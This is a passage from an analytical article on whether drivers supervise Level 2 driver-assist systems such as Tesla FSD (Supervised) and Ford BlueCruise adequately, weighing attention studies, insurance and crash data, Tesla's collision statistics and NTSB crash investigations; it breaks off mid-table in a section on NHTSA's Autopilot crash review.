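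That objection is fair, but it assumes that the driver would have been on the road anyway. Someone who expects the car to cope may drive when she would otherwise have napped or taken a taxi. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety lists this among the concerns about Level 2 systems. The owner who talked about the taboo seems more like this kind of driver than like a tired driver whom the car happened to rescue. Tesla's fatigue figures and the videos are therefore compatible, because average fatigue per mile could fall while a small group of people starts doing something that hardly anyone does deliberately in an ordinary car.

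### Do frequent interventions keep drivers alert?

If trust makes drivers miss errors, they might supervise a system more closely when it often needs help, because they can't relax. Some evidence supports this.

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, analysed almost 19,000 Autopilot disengagements in 21 Teslas. Drivers took over in a tricky situation about once every nine miles. The researchers concluded that drivers' trust in the system did not lead them to supervise it badly, and a difficult moment every ten minutes or so could well be part of the reason. But a study that starts from disengagements is bad at finding drivers who should have taken over and didn't. The drivers were also early buyers, who may have been unusually interested in what the car was doing.

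*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, an interview study, offers a more direct comparison because it covers two systems from the same maker. Users described becoming complacent with Autopilot, taking their eyes off the road for long stretches, in one case 44 miles, and working on a laptop. The researchers found no such evidence for FSD Beta, the early test version of FSD (Supervised), which also drove on city streets. The most obvious explanation is that FSD Beta made more mistakes and people knew it. The difference could also arise because city streets give a driver more to watch than a highway does, or because Tesla presented the software as a test version. People may also be less willing to admit that they used a laptop while testing experimental software.

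This explanation also fits the newcomers in Dunn and colleagues' report, who were less distracted with the systems on, perhaps because they expected trouble. And Pipkorn and colleagues expect drivers to steer more and trust a system less if it wanders in its lane.

The Swedish experiments suggest the opposite. In the second one, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, 15 minutes before it reached the garbage bag, which should have warned every driver that the system could fail. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag, about the same share as in the third experiment, where the car never drifted. Victor and colleagues suggest that one kind of failure may not prepare people for another, or that trust recovers within 15 minutes.

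A simpler reason may be that drivers who ignored the drift learned they didn't need to act, because the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds. A mistake makes people more careful only if they see it as a mistake and have to deal with it.

The Autopilot reminders suggest another limit. They came every three miles, more often than Fridman's drivers met a tricky situation, and people responded within about three seconds without becoming more attentive. Responding to a reminder is different from correcting a driving error, but frequent interventions could also become habitual. A driver who brakes every morning at the junction where her car always hesitates may become very good at handling that junction without getting better at supervising the car elsewhere.

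So frequent errors probably do keep some drivers more alert, at least to errors of a familiar kind. But this may not make anyone safer, because the errors themselves are dangerous. Suppose that drivers miss 28% of a reliable machine's errors, and that a machine with ten times as many errors keeps them so alert that they miss only 5%. Drivers would be supervising much better, but missed errors would still cause nearly 80% more crashes. For the less reliable machine to be safer, drivers would have to miss less than 2.8% of its errors. None of these studies shows an effect close to that size.

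Mütze, writing for ETSC, objects to safety that depends on the system failing regularly. The objection holds even if the system reduces crashes overall. Each failure that keeps the driver alert also puts people outside the car at risk, and they gain nothing from her being trained this way. Every fix would also make drivers less attentive, yet no engineer could be comfortable leaving a known fault in place to keep them alert.

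A carmaker can keep the driver involved by giving her part of the driving, which is better than relying on system errors, even harmless ones such as hesitating at an empty junction. Victor and colleagues recommend that a system either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that she leads and the car assists, for example by sharing the steering. IIHS similarly stresses in its safety recommendations that the driver must stay involved even as the car does more, and its researchers advise against automatic lane changes. Requiring the driver to confirm each lane change gives her a reason to check the mirror. Sharing the work this way is less comfortable, and some drivers may switch off a system that requires too much of them.

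### What driver monitoring can detect

A steering-wheel sensor detects whether someone is applying force to the wheel, which is only loosely related to attention. It can raise false alarms, as it did for the Autopilot users who already had a hand on the wheel. It can also miss inattentive drivers. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Fortune (2022) that a person can easily have a hand on the wheel and be "completely disengaged from driving".

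Cameras do better because they can estimate where the driver's eyes and head are pointing, how long she has looked away and whether her eyes are closed. The reminders on the Swedish track used this kind of information and greatly reduced long glances away from the road. In the second experiment, the first reminder appeared after a single glance away of more than 3.4 seconds, or if the driver had mostly been looking away for 12 seconds.

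Cameras can't detect what a driver expects the car to do. The track experiments test this well because a person in the back seat watched video of the driver's face and timed the glances by hand, so a poor sensor can't explain the crashes. The drivers who hit the bag had met the only monitoring requirement, which was to look at the road.

Cameras might still pick up some warning signs. Pipkorn and colleagues describe an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues of drivers' behaviour in the half hour before the obstacle appeared. Drivers were more likely to crash if they spent less time looking at the road, responded slowly to reminders, or kept their gaze unusually fixed on the centre of the road. Spending less time looking at the road was the most common pattern, and 70% of the drivers who crashed showed it.

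Simple monitoring would miss the third pattern, because a system that counts time with eyes on the road would give the staring driver an excellent score. Better software could check whether the driver's glances move between the road, the mirrors and other traffic, as they usually do when someone is driving. It could also flag drivers who respond slowly to reminders, or who respond promptly but need far too many. The Autopilot users in the fourth week would have failed that last check, although fewer of their warnings escalated.

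Any monitoring system also needs a threshold for how long a driver can look away before it gives a warning. A two-second threshold will annoy people who are reading a road sign, but with a ten-second threshold, a car at 65 miles per hour will travel about 950 feet before the warning. In August 2025 Tesla indicated that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention", and that drivers could expect fewer of the prompts it calls nags. Tanya Topka, who directs the defects office of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, quoted these statements in a letter to Tesla. She questioned how a new function fitted a Level 2 system and asked whether the function was related to the statements (Topka, 2025).

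Fewer prompts could be harmless or even useful if Tesla removes the ones that bother people who are already watching the road, because drivers might take the rest more seriously. But if Tesla lets drivers look away longer because its software has improved, the monitoring becomes more lenient just as the drivers themselves are relaxing, which is the opposite of what Koopman recommends for test programmes.

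## What crash and insurance records show

Studies of attention suggest that many people supervise a driver-assist system less closely as they get used to it, but the studies can't show whether those people crash more. Finding out requires comparing the combined crash rate of driver and system against a baseline rate, and most of the disagreement is about the baseline.

Outside researchers usually compare cars that have a driver-assist system with similar cars that don't, because they can look up a car's equipment but not whether the driver had switched it on. IIHS used this method and found no convincing benefit. Carmakers know when their systems are on, so they can compare miles driven with the system on to miles driven without it. Tesla did this and reports roughly half as many serious collisions with the system on.

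### Cars with and without the equipment

In 2021 the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, analysed insurance claims for model year 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues and model year 2013 to 2017 BMWs and Minis. Some of the Nissans had ProPILOT Assist and some of the BMWs had Driving Assistant Plus. Both were early driver-assist systems that required the driver to hold the wheel. IIHS (2024) summarised the results. The table covers claims for damage to other people's vehicles and property, relative to the same models with none of this equipment.

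| Equipment | Nissan | BMW and Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 8% fewer claims | 13% fewer claims |
| The same plus adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead | No further reduction | 25% fewer claims |
| The same plus lane centring, which completes the driver-assist system | No further reduction | No further reduction |

The 25% may not be due to adaptive cruise control, which is half of a driver-assist system. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and, on some models, worked at every speed instead of only up to 35 miles per hour.

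The lack of any further reduction from lane centring is weaker evidence than it seems. Emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, yet it lowered the Nissan claims by only 8%, because so many claims come from parking-lot and other low-speed collisions. A driver-assist system that people switch on occasionally could therefore prevent quite a few highway crashes without causing a detectable drop in HLDI's claims data.

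Cicchino, who leads research at IIHS, therefore looked for a benefit where it should be easiest to find. Using police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022, she studied the same models and kept only the crashes that such a system could plausibly prevent, in which the car ran into the back of another or drifted out of its lane. She took mileage from odometer readings and adjusted statistically for the state, the model year, and the driver's age and gender. She analysed highways separately from roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less.

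The Nissans with ProPILOT Assist did better than Nissans that had only emergency braking or lane departure prevention, which steers a drifting car back into its lane:

| Type of crash | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departure | 25% lower | 31% lower |

Cars with ProPILOT Assist have a quarter fewer of these crashes on highways, but they also have fewer on slow roads, where drivers seldom use such systems. Below 37 miles per hour, Nissan's lane centring works only when the car is following another one. Something else about these cars or their owners must therefore explain much of the difference on slow roads. It presumably lowers their highway crash rate too, so the system itself probably prevents fewer than a quarter of these highway crashes.

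Better headlights may partly explain the lower crash rates of Rogues with ProPILOT Assist. Rogues of that age came with headlights that IIHS rates as poor unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better ones. On highways in the dark, the cars with ProPILOT Assist had a 43% lower rate of lane departure crashes. Headlights matter less for rear-end crashes, since the car in front has taillights, so the people who paid for the option may also have been more careful drivers.

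Cicchino acknowledges a weakness in the check on slow roads. She knew how far the cars had travelled but not on which roads. Suppose Rogues without ProPILOT Assist do 40% of their miles on highways and those with it do 50%, because people with long commutes are more likely to pay for it. The equipped cars' rear-end crash rate per mile would then be 41% lower on highways, instead of 26%, and 32% lower on other roads, instead of 43%. The slow-road difference would disappear only if the equipped cars did about 66% of their miles on highways, which seems too many. The Nissan figures could include some real benefit, but these data can't separate it from other factors.

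### Why the BMW result settles little

BMWs with Driving Assistant Plus had an 11% lower rate of lane departure crashes on highways than BMWs with lane departure prevention alone. The number of crashes was small, so the true rate could plausibly be from 32% lower to 17% higher.

How often drivers use the system also matters. If miles with the system on are about as risky as other miles, then

reduction in the study = share of miles with the system on × reduction while it is on.

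Nobody knows how much of their highway driving the BMW drivers did with the system on. In a trial of Volvo's system that Cicchino cites, drivers had it on for an average of 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version. Owners who used GM's Super Cruise had it on for an average of 40% of the highway miles where it was available, but 28% of the cars with Super Cruise had never been driven with it on. Suppose the BMW drivers used their system for 20% of highway miles and it prevented half of the lane departure crashes while it was on. The study would then find a 10% reduction, close to what it found. The BMW result is therefore equally compatible with a very good system that people seldom use and a useless one.

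The same formula makes the Nissan result look suspicious. Even if no car ever hit another while using ProPILOT Assist, drivers would need to have it on for at least 26% of their highway miles to reduce rear-end crashes by 26%.

Nobody has yet demonstrated a safety benefit from these systems. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, went further than the data by concluding that they are "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats", though that is a sensible default for a safety organisation. The newest cars in the study are now seven years old, and their systems were early designs. Cicchino also cites a study of Super Cruise by Leslie and colleagues that found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between GM cars with and without it. None of this work covers systems that drive on city streets.

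### How emergency braking compares

The evidence for emergency braking is much better. In Cicchino's study, Nissans with it were 49% less likely per mile to rear-end another car on a highway. American studies that combine several carmakers found reductions of 49% to 50% on all roads. Lane departure prevention reduces the crashes it addresses by only 7% to 12%.

Emergency braking is also easier to study. Most drivers leave it on all the time, so comparing cars with and without it comes close to measuring the effect of using it. It acts on one kind of crash, so researchers know which crashes to count. A driver-assist system could conceivably prevent as many crashes and still be harder to prove effective.

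A system that works mainly on highways can prevent only a small share of crashes. In 2021, American drivers covered 26% of their miles on interstates but had 10% of their crashes there. Rear-end and unintended lane departure crashes on interstates made up 6% of all police-reported crashes. If drivers used a system for half their interstate miles, and it prevented every such crash while in use, it would prevent 3% of all crashes, including some that emergency braking already prevents. The share of deaths it could prevent may be larger, because highway crashes happen at high speed. FSD (Supervised) isn't subject to this limit, because people also use it in towns.

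### Tesla's comparison with its own cars

Tesla's best evidence is the collision study in its European file, which covers North America from January to October 2025. It compares collision rates per million miles for FSD (Supervised) and for manual driving in Teslas that have emergency braking and other active safety features. A collision counts as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint.

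| Type of road | FSD (Supervised) | Manual driving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial roads, which carry through traffic | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collectors, the busier streets within towns | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local streets | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

There were 382 major collisions with FSD (Supervised) in 1.9 billion miles, so chance can't explain these differences. The rate of minor collisions was also 48% to 59% lower. Tesla compares miles on the same type of road, which avoids the most basic mistake of comparing highway driving with the system to city driving without it.

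Tesla lists several factors it could not control for, including weather, traffic density, time of day, road surface, lighting and how complicated the driving was. Its examples of complicated driving are unprotected turns, merges in heavy traffic and construction zones. Tesla's manual lists construction zones and some unprotected turns as places where drivers may need to intervene, so people probably use the system less readily there than on an open road.

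The list leaves out who was driving and which car they drove. The FSD figures come only from Teslas with Hardware 4, the generation of computer that Tesla wants to use in Europe, but Tesla doesn't mention any such restriction for the manual group. Some of the difference may therefore be due to the FSD cars being newer.

Tesla's file also shows how much circumstances alone can matter. On European highways, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.117 major collisions per million miles, 45% fewer than the same kind of cars on North American highways. American drivers get the same reduction with FSD (Supervised). This difference between regions doesn't prove that circumstances explain the American result, but a hidden factor large enough to do so wouldn't be unusual.

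Airbags are also a poor measure of harm to people outside the car. A two-tonne car that hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 kilometres per hour slows by only about 2 kilometres per hour. That is often too little to set off an airbag and well below the 8 kilometres per hour that Tesla requires to count a minor collision. The study could therefore miss many of the crashes that matter most to anyone worried about risk shifting onto pedestrians and cyclists.

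### The same cars against a different baseline

Tesla's advertising uses a different comparison, with the average American vehicle. In late 2025, Koopman worked through the highway figures on Tesla's safety page:

| Highway driving | Miles per major collision | FSD (Supervised) does better by |
|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 8.9 million | |
| Manual driving in Teslas with active safety features | 5 million | 1.8 times |
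| US average | 1.5 million | 5.9 times |

Most of the sixfold advantage is present even with the system off, and this also holds when all roads are taken together. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), the February edition of Tesla's figures showed one major collision per 2.2 million miles for manual driving with active safety features, one per 855,000 for older Teslas without them, and one per 660,000 nationally. Teslas driven manually with active safety features therefore went 3.3 times as far per major collision as the national average.

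By November 2026, Tesla had raised its advertised claim to nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's newsletter. If the February baselines have hardly changed, nine times fewer major collisions than the average vehicle is about 2.7 times fewer than a comparable Tesla driven manually.

The US average for highways is Tesla's estimate. The federal data on towed cars behind its national benchmark don't separate highways from other roads in a way that matches Tesla's own data, so Tesla calculates how its manual collision rate differs between the two road types and applies the same proportions to the whole country. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid" one and thinks the national average merely reinforces it. Tesla seems right about the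 fleet comparison, so the national average is an odd choice for the headline.

### Adjusting for roads and drivers

Noah Goodall tried to compare crash rates with Autopilot and manual driving more fairly, using Tesla's older data. People used Autopilot mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile, so it would have looked safer than manual driving even if it made no difference. Cicchino notes that when Goodall adjusted for the amount of highway driving, the two crash rates were closer together than Tesla had reported. Goodall also adjusted for the drivers' ages.

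The newer figures in Tesla's European file allow the same adjustment for road type. On all roads combined, FSD (Supervised) had 0.20 major collisions per million miles, 61% lower than the 0.51 for manual driving. But 63% of the FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the manual miles. If manual drivers had kept their own collision rate on each type of road but divided their miles between roads as FSD users did, their overall rate would have been 0.39. The FSD rate is 49% lower than that, so the road mix accounts for only part of the difference.

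European customers provide a newer and much smaller set of data. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres with the system on, up to late August 2026, compared with 627 in 1,296 million kilometres of manual driving. Tesla describes this as 4.1 times fewer crashes. The same adjustment for highways lowers the figure to about 3.4. With only 12 collisions, chance alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 6.5. In July, with less data, Tesla had reported 5.2 times fewer crashes.

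Tesla doesn't publish the data needed to adjust for drivers' ages, and some invented numbers show why that could matter. Suppose drivers under 25 crash three times as often per mile as everyone else. They drive 10% of the manual miles but only 2% of the miles with the system on, perhaps because parents make their teenagers drive without it. The system would then appear to reduce crashes per mile by 13% even if it had no effect.

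### Which way each flaw pushes the result

Several of the best-known objections apply only when Tesla compares itself with the national average.

| Problem | Compared with the US average | Compared with manual driving in Teslas |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla counts airbag crashes; the federal figure counts crashes with towed cars | Favours FSD, by a factor of about three | No effect |
| Teslas are newer than the average car | Favours FSD | May favour FSD a little |
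| Some crashes never reach the police | Counts against FSD | No effect |
| Severe crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them | Favours FSD | Probably little effect |
| Drivers choose easier miles | Favours FSD | Favours FSD |
| Tesla looks back only five seconds | Favours FSD | Favours FSD |

In May 2026, Reuters investigated Tesla's practice of comparing its own airbag crashes with a federal count that includes tow-away crashes. Many cars are towed without an airbag having deployed, so the federal count includes much milder crashes than Tesla's. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison using airbag crashes for both. He examined a claim Tesla first made in July 2025 that its cars went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. At the time, Tesla still combined FSD (Supervised) and Autopilot. Benedetti found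 that the cars went about three times as far. If the ninefold claim has the same flaw, it would also shrink to about three. Benedetti doesn't consider even his lower figure the true benefit, because the comparison's other problems remain.

Age is one difference between Teslas and other American vehicles. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for American vehicles in general, according to figures that Reuters cites. Most of the older vehicles lack emergency braking.

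Tesla points out that unreported crashes make the average American driver look safer than they are, which biases the comparison against Tesla. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries are never reported to the police. Tesla's point is fair, though crashes that require a tow truck are probably more likely than most to be reported.

Koopman also knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data because the damage was too severe. Tesla's count therefore omits some of the worst crashes, which the federal count includes. Tesla should also miss some severe crashes in manual driving, so much of the bias should cancel out when assisted and manual driving in Teslas are compared.

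Both comparisons are affected by which miles are driven with the system on. Koopman mentions reports that FSD (Supervised) turns itself off in sun glare, which leaves the driver to do those dangerous miles manually. Reuters cites research showing that people often avoid using driver-assist systems in complicated traffic. The system may also get some riskier miles, since tired or drunk drivers have a reason to switch it on. But across all drivers, it probably gets the easier miles.

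Tesla attributes a collision to FSD (Supervised) if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. If a driver takes control eight seconds before impact because the system has put the car in danger, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after the system switches off. This longer window includes more failed takeovers, but also some crashes unrelated to the system, such as when a driver switches it off on an exit ramp and is hit at the first junction.

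At the manual collision rate for each type of road, the FSD miles in Tesla's study would have produced about 750 major collisions instead of 382. The five-second window could explain that whole gap only if Tesla missed nearly as many collisions as it counted, which is hard to believe. The choice of miles could explain more of the gap. If the miles that people choose for FSD (Supervised) are half as dangerous as other miles on the same type of road, the system does not reduce major collisions.

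That would be strong selection, but nobody outside Tesla can measure it. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show that the system makes driving more dangerous, and that Tesla's safety page supports no useful conclusion either way. He is right about the comparison with the national average, but his conclusion seems too dismissive if applied to the later collision study in the European file, which addresses some of his complaints. The study uses comparable Teslas as a baseline, separates four types of road, and defines highways as limited-access roads, whereas Koopman couldn't tell from the safety page what counted as a highway. Given this study, a real reduction in airbag crashes is more likely than not, but the 40% to 69% estimate is probably too high.

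### Can anyone check the figures?

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacts its federal crash reports and that the file behind the system's approval in the Netherlands is sealed. Tesla says it spent several months auditing the collision data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, to check whether each collision should be attributed to the system or the driver and whether any appeared twice. The audit is a useful check on the counting, but it can't correct for drivers choosing when to use the system.

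In *Tesla's record month*, Electrek's Fred Lambert (2026) found federal reports of 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assist systems in July 2026, more than in any earlier month. Four were fatal. Without knowing how many miles were driven, we can't tell from this count whether the system is getting worse. Tesla's customers were already driving more than 20 million miles a day with FSD (Supervised) early that year, so the increase in crashes could simply reflect more driving.

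Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than miles. In the first nine months of 2026, federal reports included 536 airbag crashes on highways and 414 elsewhere, up 160% and 186% from the year before. Some increase in crashes per mile is expected because people now use the system more in towns. The share of miles driven off the highway rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the 2025 collision rates, that shift alone would raise major collisions per mile by about 7%.

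The federal reports also allow a rough check on Tesla's own numbers. At 20 million miles a day, 950 airbag crashes in nine months is one per 5.7 million miles. Tesla's 2025 data work out to one per 5 million. The federal rate is lower even though it uses the longer 30-second window, so this comparison gives no sign that the shorter window leaves out many crashes. But the rates may be close partly by chance, because the federal count includes crashes with Autopilot, while the mileage includes driving in other countries and has probably grown since the start of the year.

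### What insurers know

An insurer loses money if it misjudges risk, so its prices might be better evidence than a carmaker's advertising. In January 2026, Lemonade announced that it would cut its per-mile rates by about 50% while FSD (Supervised) is on, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). The insurer identifies those miles using data from the cars. Shai Wininger, Lemonade's co-founder, said that Teslas driven with the system have "far fewer accidents".

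But Lemonade explains the discount to customers by citing Tesla's figures, not its own claims data. Tesla reports 52% fewer crashes overall, 14% fewer on highways and 63% fewer elsewhere. The discount therefore shows that an insurer found these figures credible enough to base a price on, or good enough for marketing, but it adds no independent data. The 14% for highways is also far from the 45% in Tesla's European file, which shows how much such figures depend on the method. Even if Lemonade did base the price on its own claims data, it would only need to know that miles with the system on are cheaper to insure, not whether that's because of the system, the roads or the customers.

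Ordinary insurance records are little help in judging FSD (Supervised). Koopman notes that Teslas have a lacklustre record for injury and medical claims, which is a fair reply to anyone who calls them the safest cars on the road. But FSD (Supervised) accounted for only about 7% of the miles in Tesla's North American study. If the system halved crashes on those miles, total claims would fall by less than 4%.

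Lemonade may soon have better evidence. Wininger reported in March 2026 that half of its customers with FSD (Supervised) use it for 90% to 100% of their driving, according to Tesla North's *50% of Tesla FSD Users on Lemonade Insurance are Now Fully Autonomous* (2026). These customers can't be saving the system for easy miles. If Lemonade compared their claims with those of similar Tesla owners who never use it, the choice of miles would hardly affect the result. The two groups of drivers may still differ, and comparing the same customers before and after they start using the system would help account for that.

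### The study that would settle it

Cicchino wants research that records when drivers have the system on and in what conditions. Waymo already adjusts for cities and road types when it compares its driverless cars with human drivers. Tesla could go further by matching each mile driven with the system on to a manual mile in the same model of car, on the same stretch of road, at the same hour and in the same weather. It could also repeat Cicchino's check on slow roads by looking at how often FSD users crash when they drive manually. If they still crash half as often as other owners, their lower crash rate is due to how they drive and not to the system.

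A randomised trial would be better still. Tesla could take owners whose cars can run FSD (Supervised) but who don't pay for it, and give a randomly chosen half of them the system free for a year. An independent body would then count every major collision in both groups, whether the system was on or off. Random selection would make the two groups similar in age, roads and caution. Nobody would need to decide how many seconds before a crash to check whether the system was on, because a crash after a late takeover would count against the group that has the system, as would a crash caused by someone who fell asleep while using it.

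A trial this simple needs a lot of cars. Suppose the owners who get the system use it for half their miles, and it halves their major collisions while it is on. Their total major collisions would fall by 25%. At the collision rate for manual driving in Tesla's study and 12,000 miles a year, the trial would need about 36,000 cars in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States.

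Deaths are much harder to study because they occur only about once per 89 million miles. Detecting the same 25% reduction within a year would take about 1.6 million cars in each group. Researchers could run the trial for longer, but Tesla would keep updating the software, so the result would describe a mixture of outdated versions. The trial could also count injuries, which are far more common than deaths. These would include injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, which the airbag figures can miss.

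## What crash investigations show about failed supervision

Crash investigations can show how supervision fails, which crash rates can't. The best evidence comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an American agency that investigates selected crashes, names a probable cause and recommends changes, though it can't require them. Its investigators can often use a car's records to reconstruct the last few seconds before impact.

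### Mountain View, 2018: the car steered at a barrier

On March 23, 2018, a 38-year-old man was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model X on a highway in Mountain View, California. An exit lane split off to the left ahead of him, with a concrete barrier between the exit and the main road. About seven seconds before the crash, the car began to steer left, into the paved wedge in front of the barrier. In the last three seconds, when it no longer had a car ahead to follow, it accelerated from 62 to 71 miles per hour. The man didn't brake or steer before the crash, and he died of his injuries.

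The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* found that the probable cause was that Autopilot steered the car into the area between diverging highway lanes "due to system limitations" and the driver didn't respond. He was probably distracted by a game on his phone, and he relied too much on Autopilot. The agency added that Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring made it easier for him to stop paying attention.

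Drivers may fail to intervene even where they know their car makes mistakes. This driver had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before, but he still didn't react when the car reached the spot.

### Delray Beach, 2019: a truck crossed the road

On March 1, 2019, a man in Delray Beach, Florida, switched on Autopilot in his Tesla Model 3 about ten seconds before a fatal crash. For nearly all of the last eight seconds the car detected no hands on the wheel, according to Overdrive's *Tesla sedan’s Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*. A truck rolled past a stop sign and began to cross the highway at about 11 miles per hour. Neither Autopilot nor the driver braked, and the car went under the trailer at 69 miles per hour.

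The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint. If the truck was about 70 feet long, its front had crossed the car's path roughly three seconds earlier, when the car was nearly 300 feet away. Stopping in that distance would have taken a quick reaction, but an attentive driver could also have seen the truck fail to stop at the sign.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on automation". It also faults Tesla for letting people use Autopilot in conditions it wasn't designed for, and NHTSA for having no way to check whether carmakers prevent this.

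In the 2016 crash that led to calls for Tesla to disable Autopilot, a truck had also crossed in front of a car, and the NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield as part of the cause there too. In July 2023, in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y hit a turning tractor-trailer that an attentive driver would have seen in time to avoid.

### Tempe, 2018: the supervisor was paid to watch

The car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, was a driverless prototype that Uber was testing, not a driver-assist system. But it depended on a person in the same way, and she was an employee whose job was to supervise it.

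Uber's software detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never predicted her path correctly. It identified the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking, to avoid hard braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory emergency braking while its own software was driving. The remaining safeguard was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the crash and took the wheel too late.

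The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their growing complacency. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

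This crash is a reason to be cautious about Tesla's finding that its own engineering drivers check carefully before lane changes. People who supervise for a living may do it better on average, but they can still take their eyes off the road.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024: two drivers who passed as attentive

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) contains the most detailed record. It covers two night-time crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise. On February 24, 2024, a Mach-E in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a highway and killed its driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed both of their drivers. One of the cars had apparently broken down, and the other car's driver had stopped to help.

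| Seconds before impact | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Warning to look at the road | |
| 26 | | Warning to look at the road |
| 12 | The Honda is in view | |
| 8 | Second warning | |
| 5 | Driver is glancing between the navigation screen and the road | Stopped cars are in view unless traffic hides them; driver is facing forward |
| 2 | A photo shows one eye apparently closed and the other partly open | A photo shows the driver holding what looks like a phone |
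| 0.4 | | Sensors register a stationary vehicle, with a confidence of 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 or less | Driver's last glance at the road | The system requests a collision warning |

Both cars were travelling at over 70 miles per hour, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. In each case, a car ahead had just swerved around the stopped vehicles.

BlueCruise hadn't malfunctioned in the usual sense, because above 65 miles per hour the cruise control in these cars is designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, a limit the owner's manual doesn't mention. Ford could therefore tell CNN, in a statement carried by KTVZ, that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Ford chose this design because sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers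 the traffic behind. Like Uber, it had accepted more missed hazards in exchange for fewer false alarms, and relied on a person to catch the hazards the system missed.

Emergency braking was switched on in both cars and didn't help either. Ford told the NTSB it wouldn't expect current systems of this type to recognise a stationary vehicle at night at highway speed. So a distracted person driving the same car manually would probably have had no more protection. A federal rule that applies to most new cars from September 2029 should change that by requiring emergency braking to activate in such conditions. The NTSB calculates that if braking had started 146 feet before the Honda, the car would have hit it at about 39 miles per hour instead of 74.

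The driver monitoring failed too. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for a total of 0.4 to 1 second (the NTSB gives both figures), yet the monitoring software rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In principle, a driver could look away for about 96% of a trip without getting a warning.

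In Philadelphia the software rated the driver attentive with high confidence because she was facing the windshield. It couldn't distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone held up in front of her. She had also been drinking, and the NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit. BlueCruise allowed her to drive at 72 miles per hour in a work zone with a limit of 45. At 45 she would have had nearly eight seconds to see the stopped cars instead of about five, and emergency braking would have been more likely to work.

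The NTSB named distraction caused by overreliance as a probable cause of both crashes, along with alcohol in the Philadelphia crash. Contributing causes included the car's inability to detect the Honda in the San Antonio crash and, in the Philadelphia crash, Ford's failure to connect its speed-limiting feature properly to BlueCruise. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that her case had no trial date. NHTSA had three open investigations of BlueCruise at about that time, according to the reporter David Shepardson.

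### What NHTSA found in 956 Autopilot crashes

A few detailed cases could all be unusual. NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot is better evidence of a pattern because it covered 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside about half of them, including 165 in which another vehicle was at fault and 75 that involved FSD Beta. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups.

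In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard, as NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains:

| Hazard visible for | Crashes |
|---|---|
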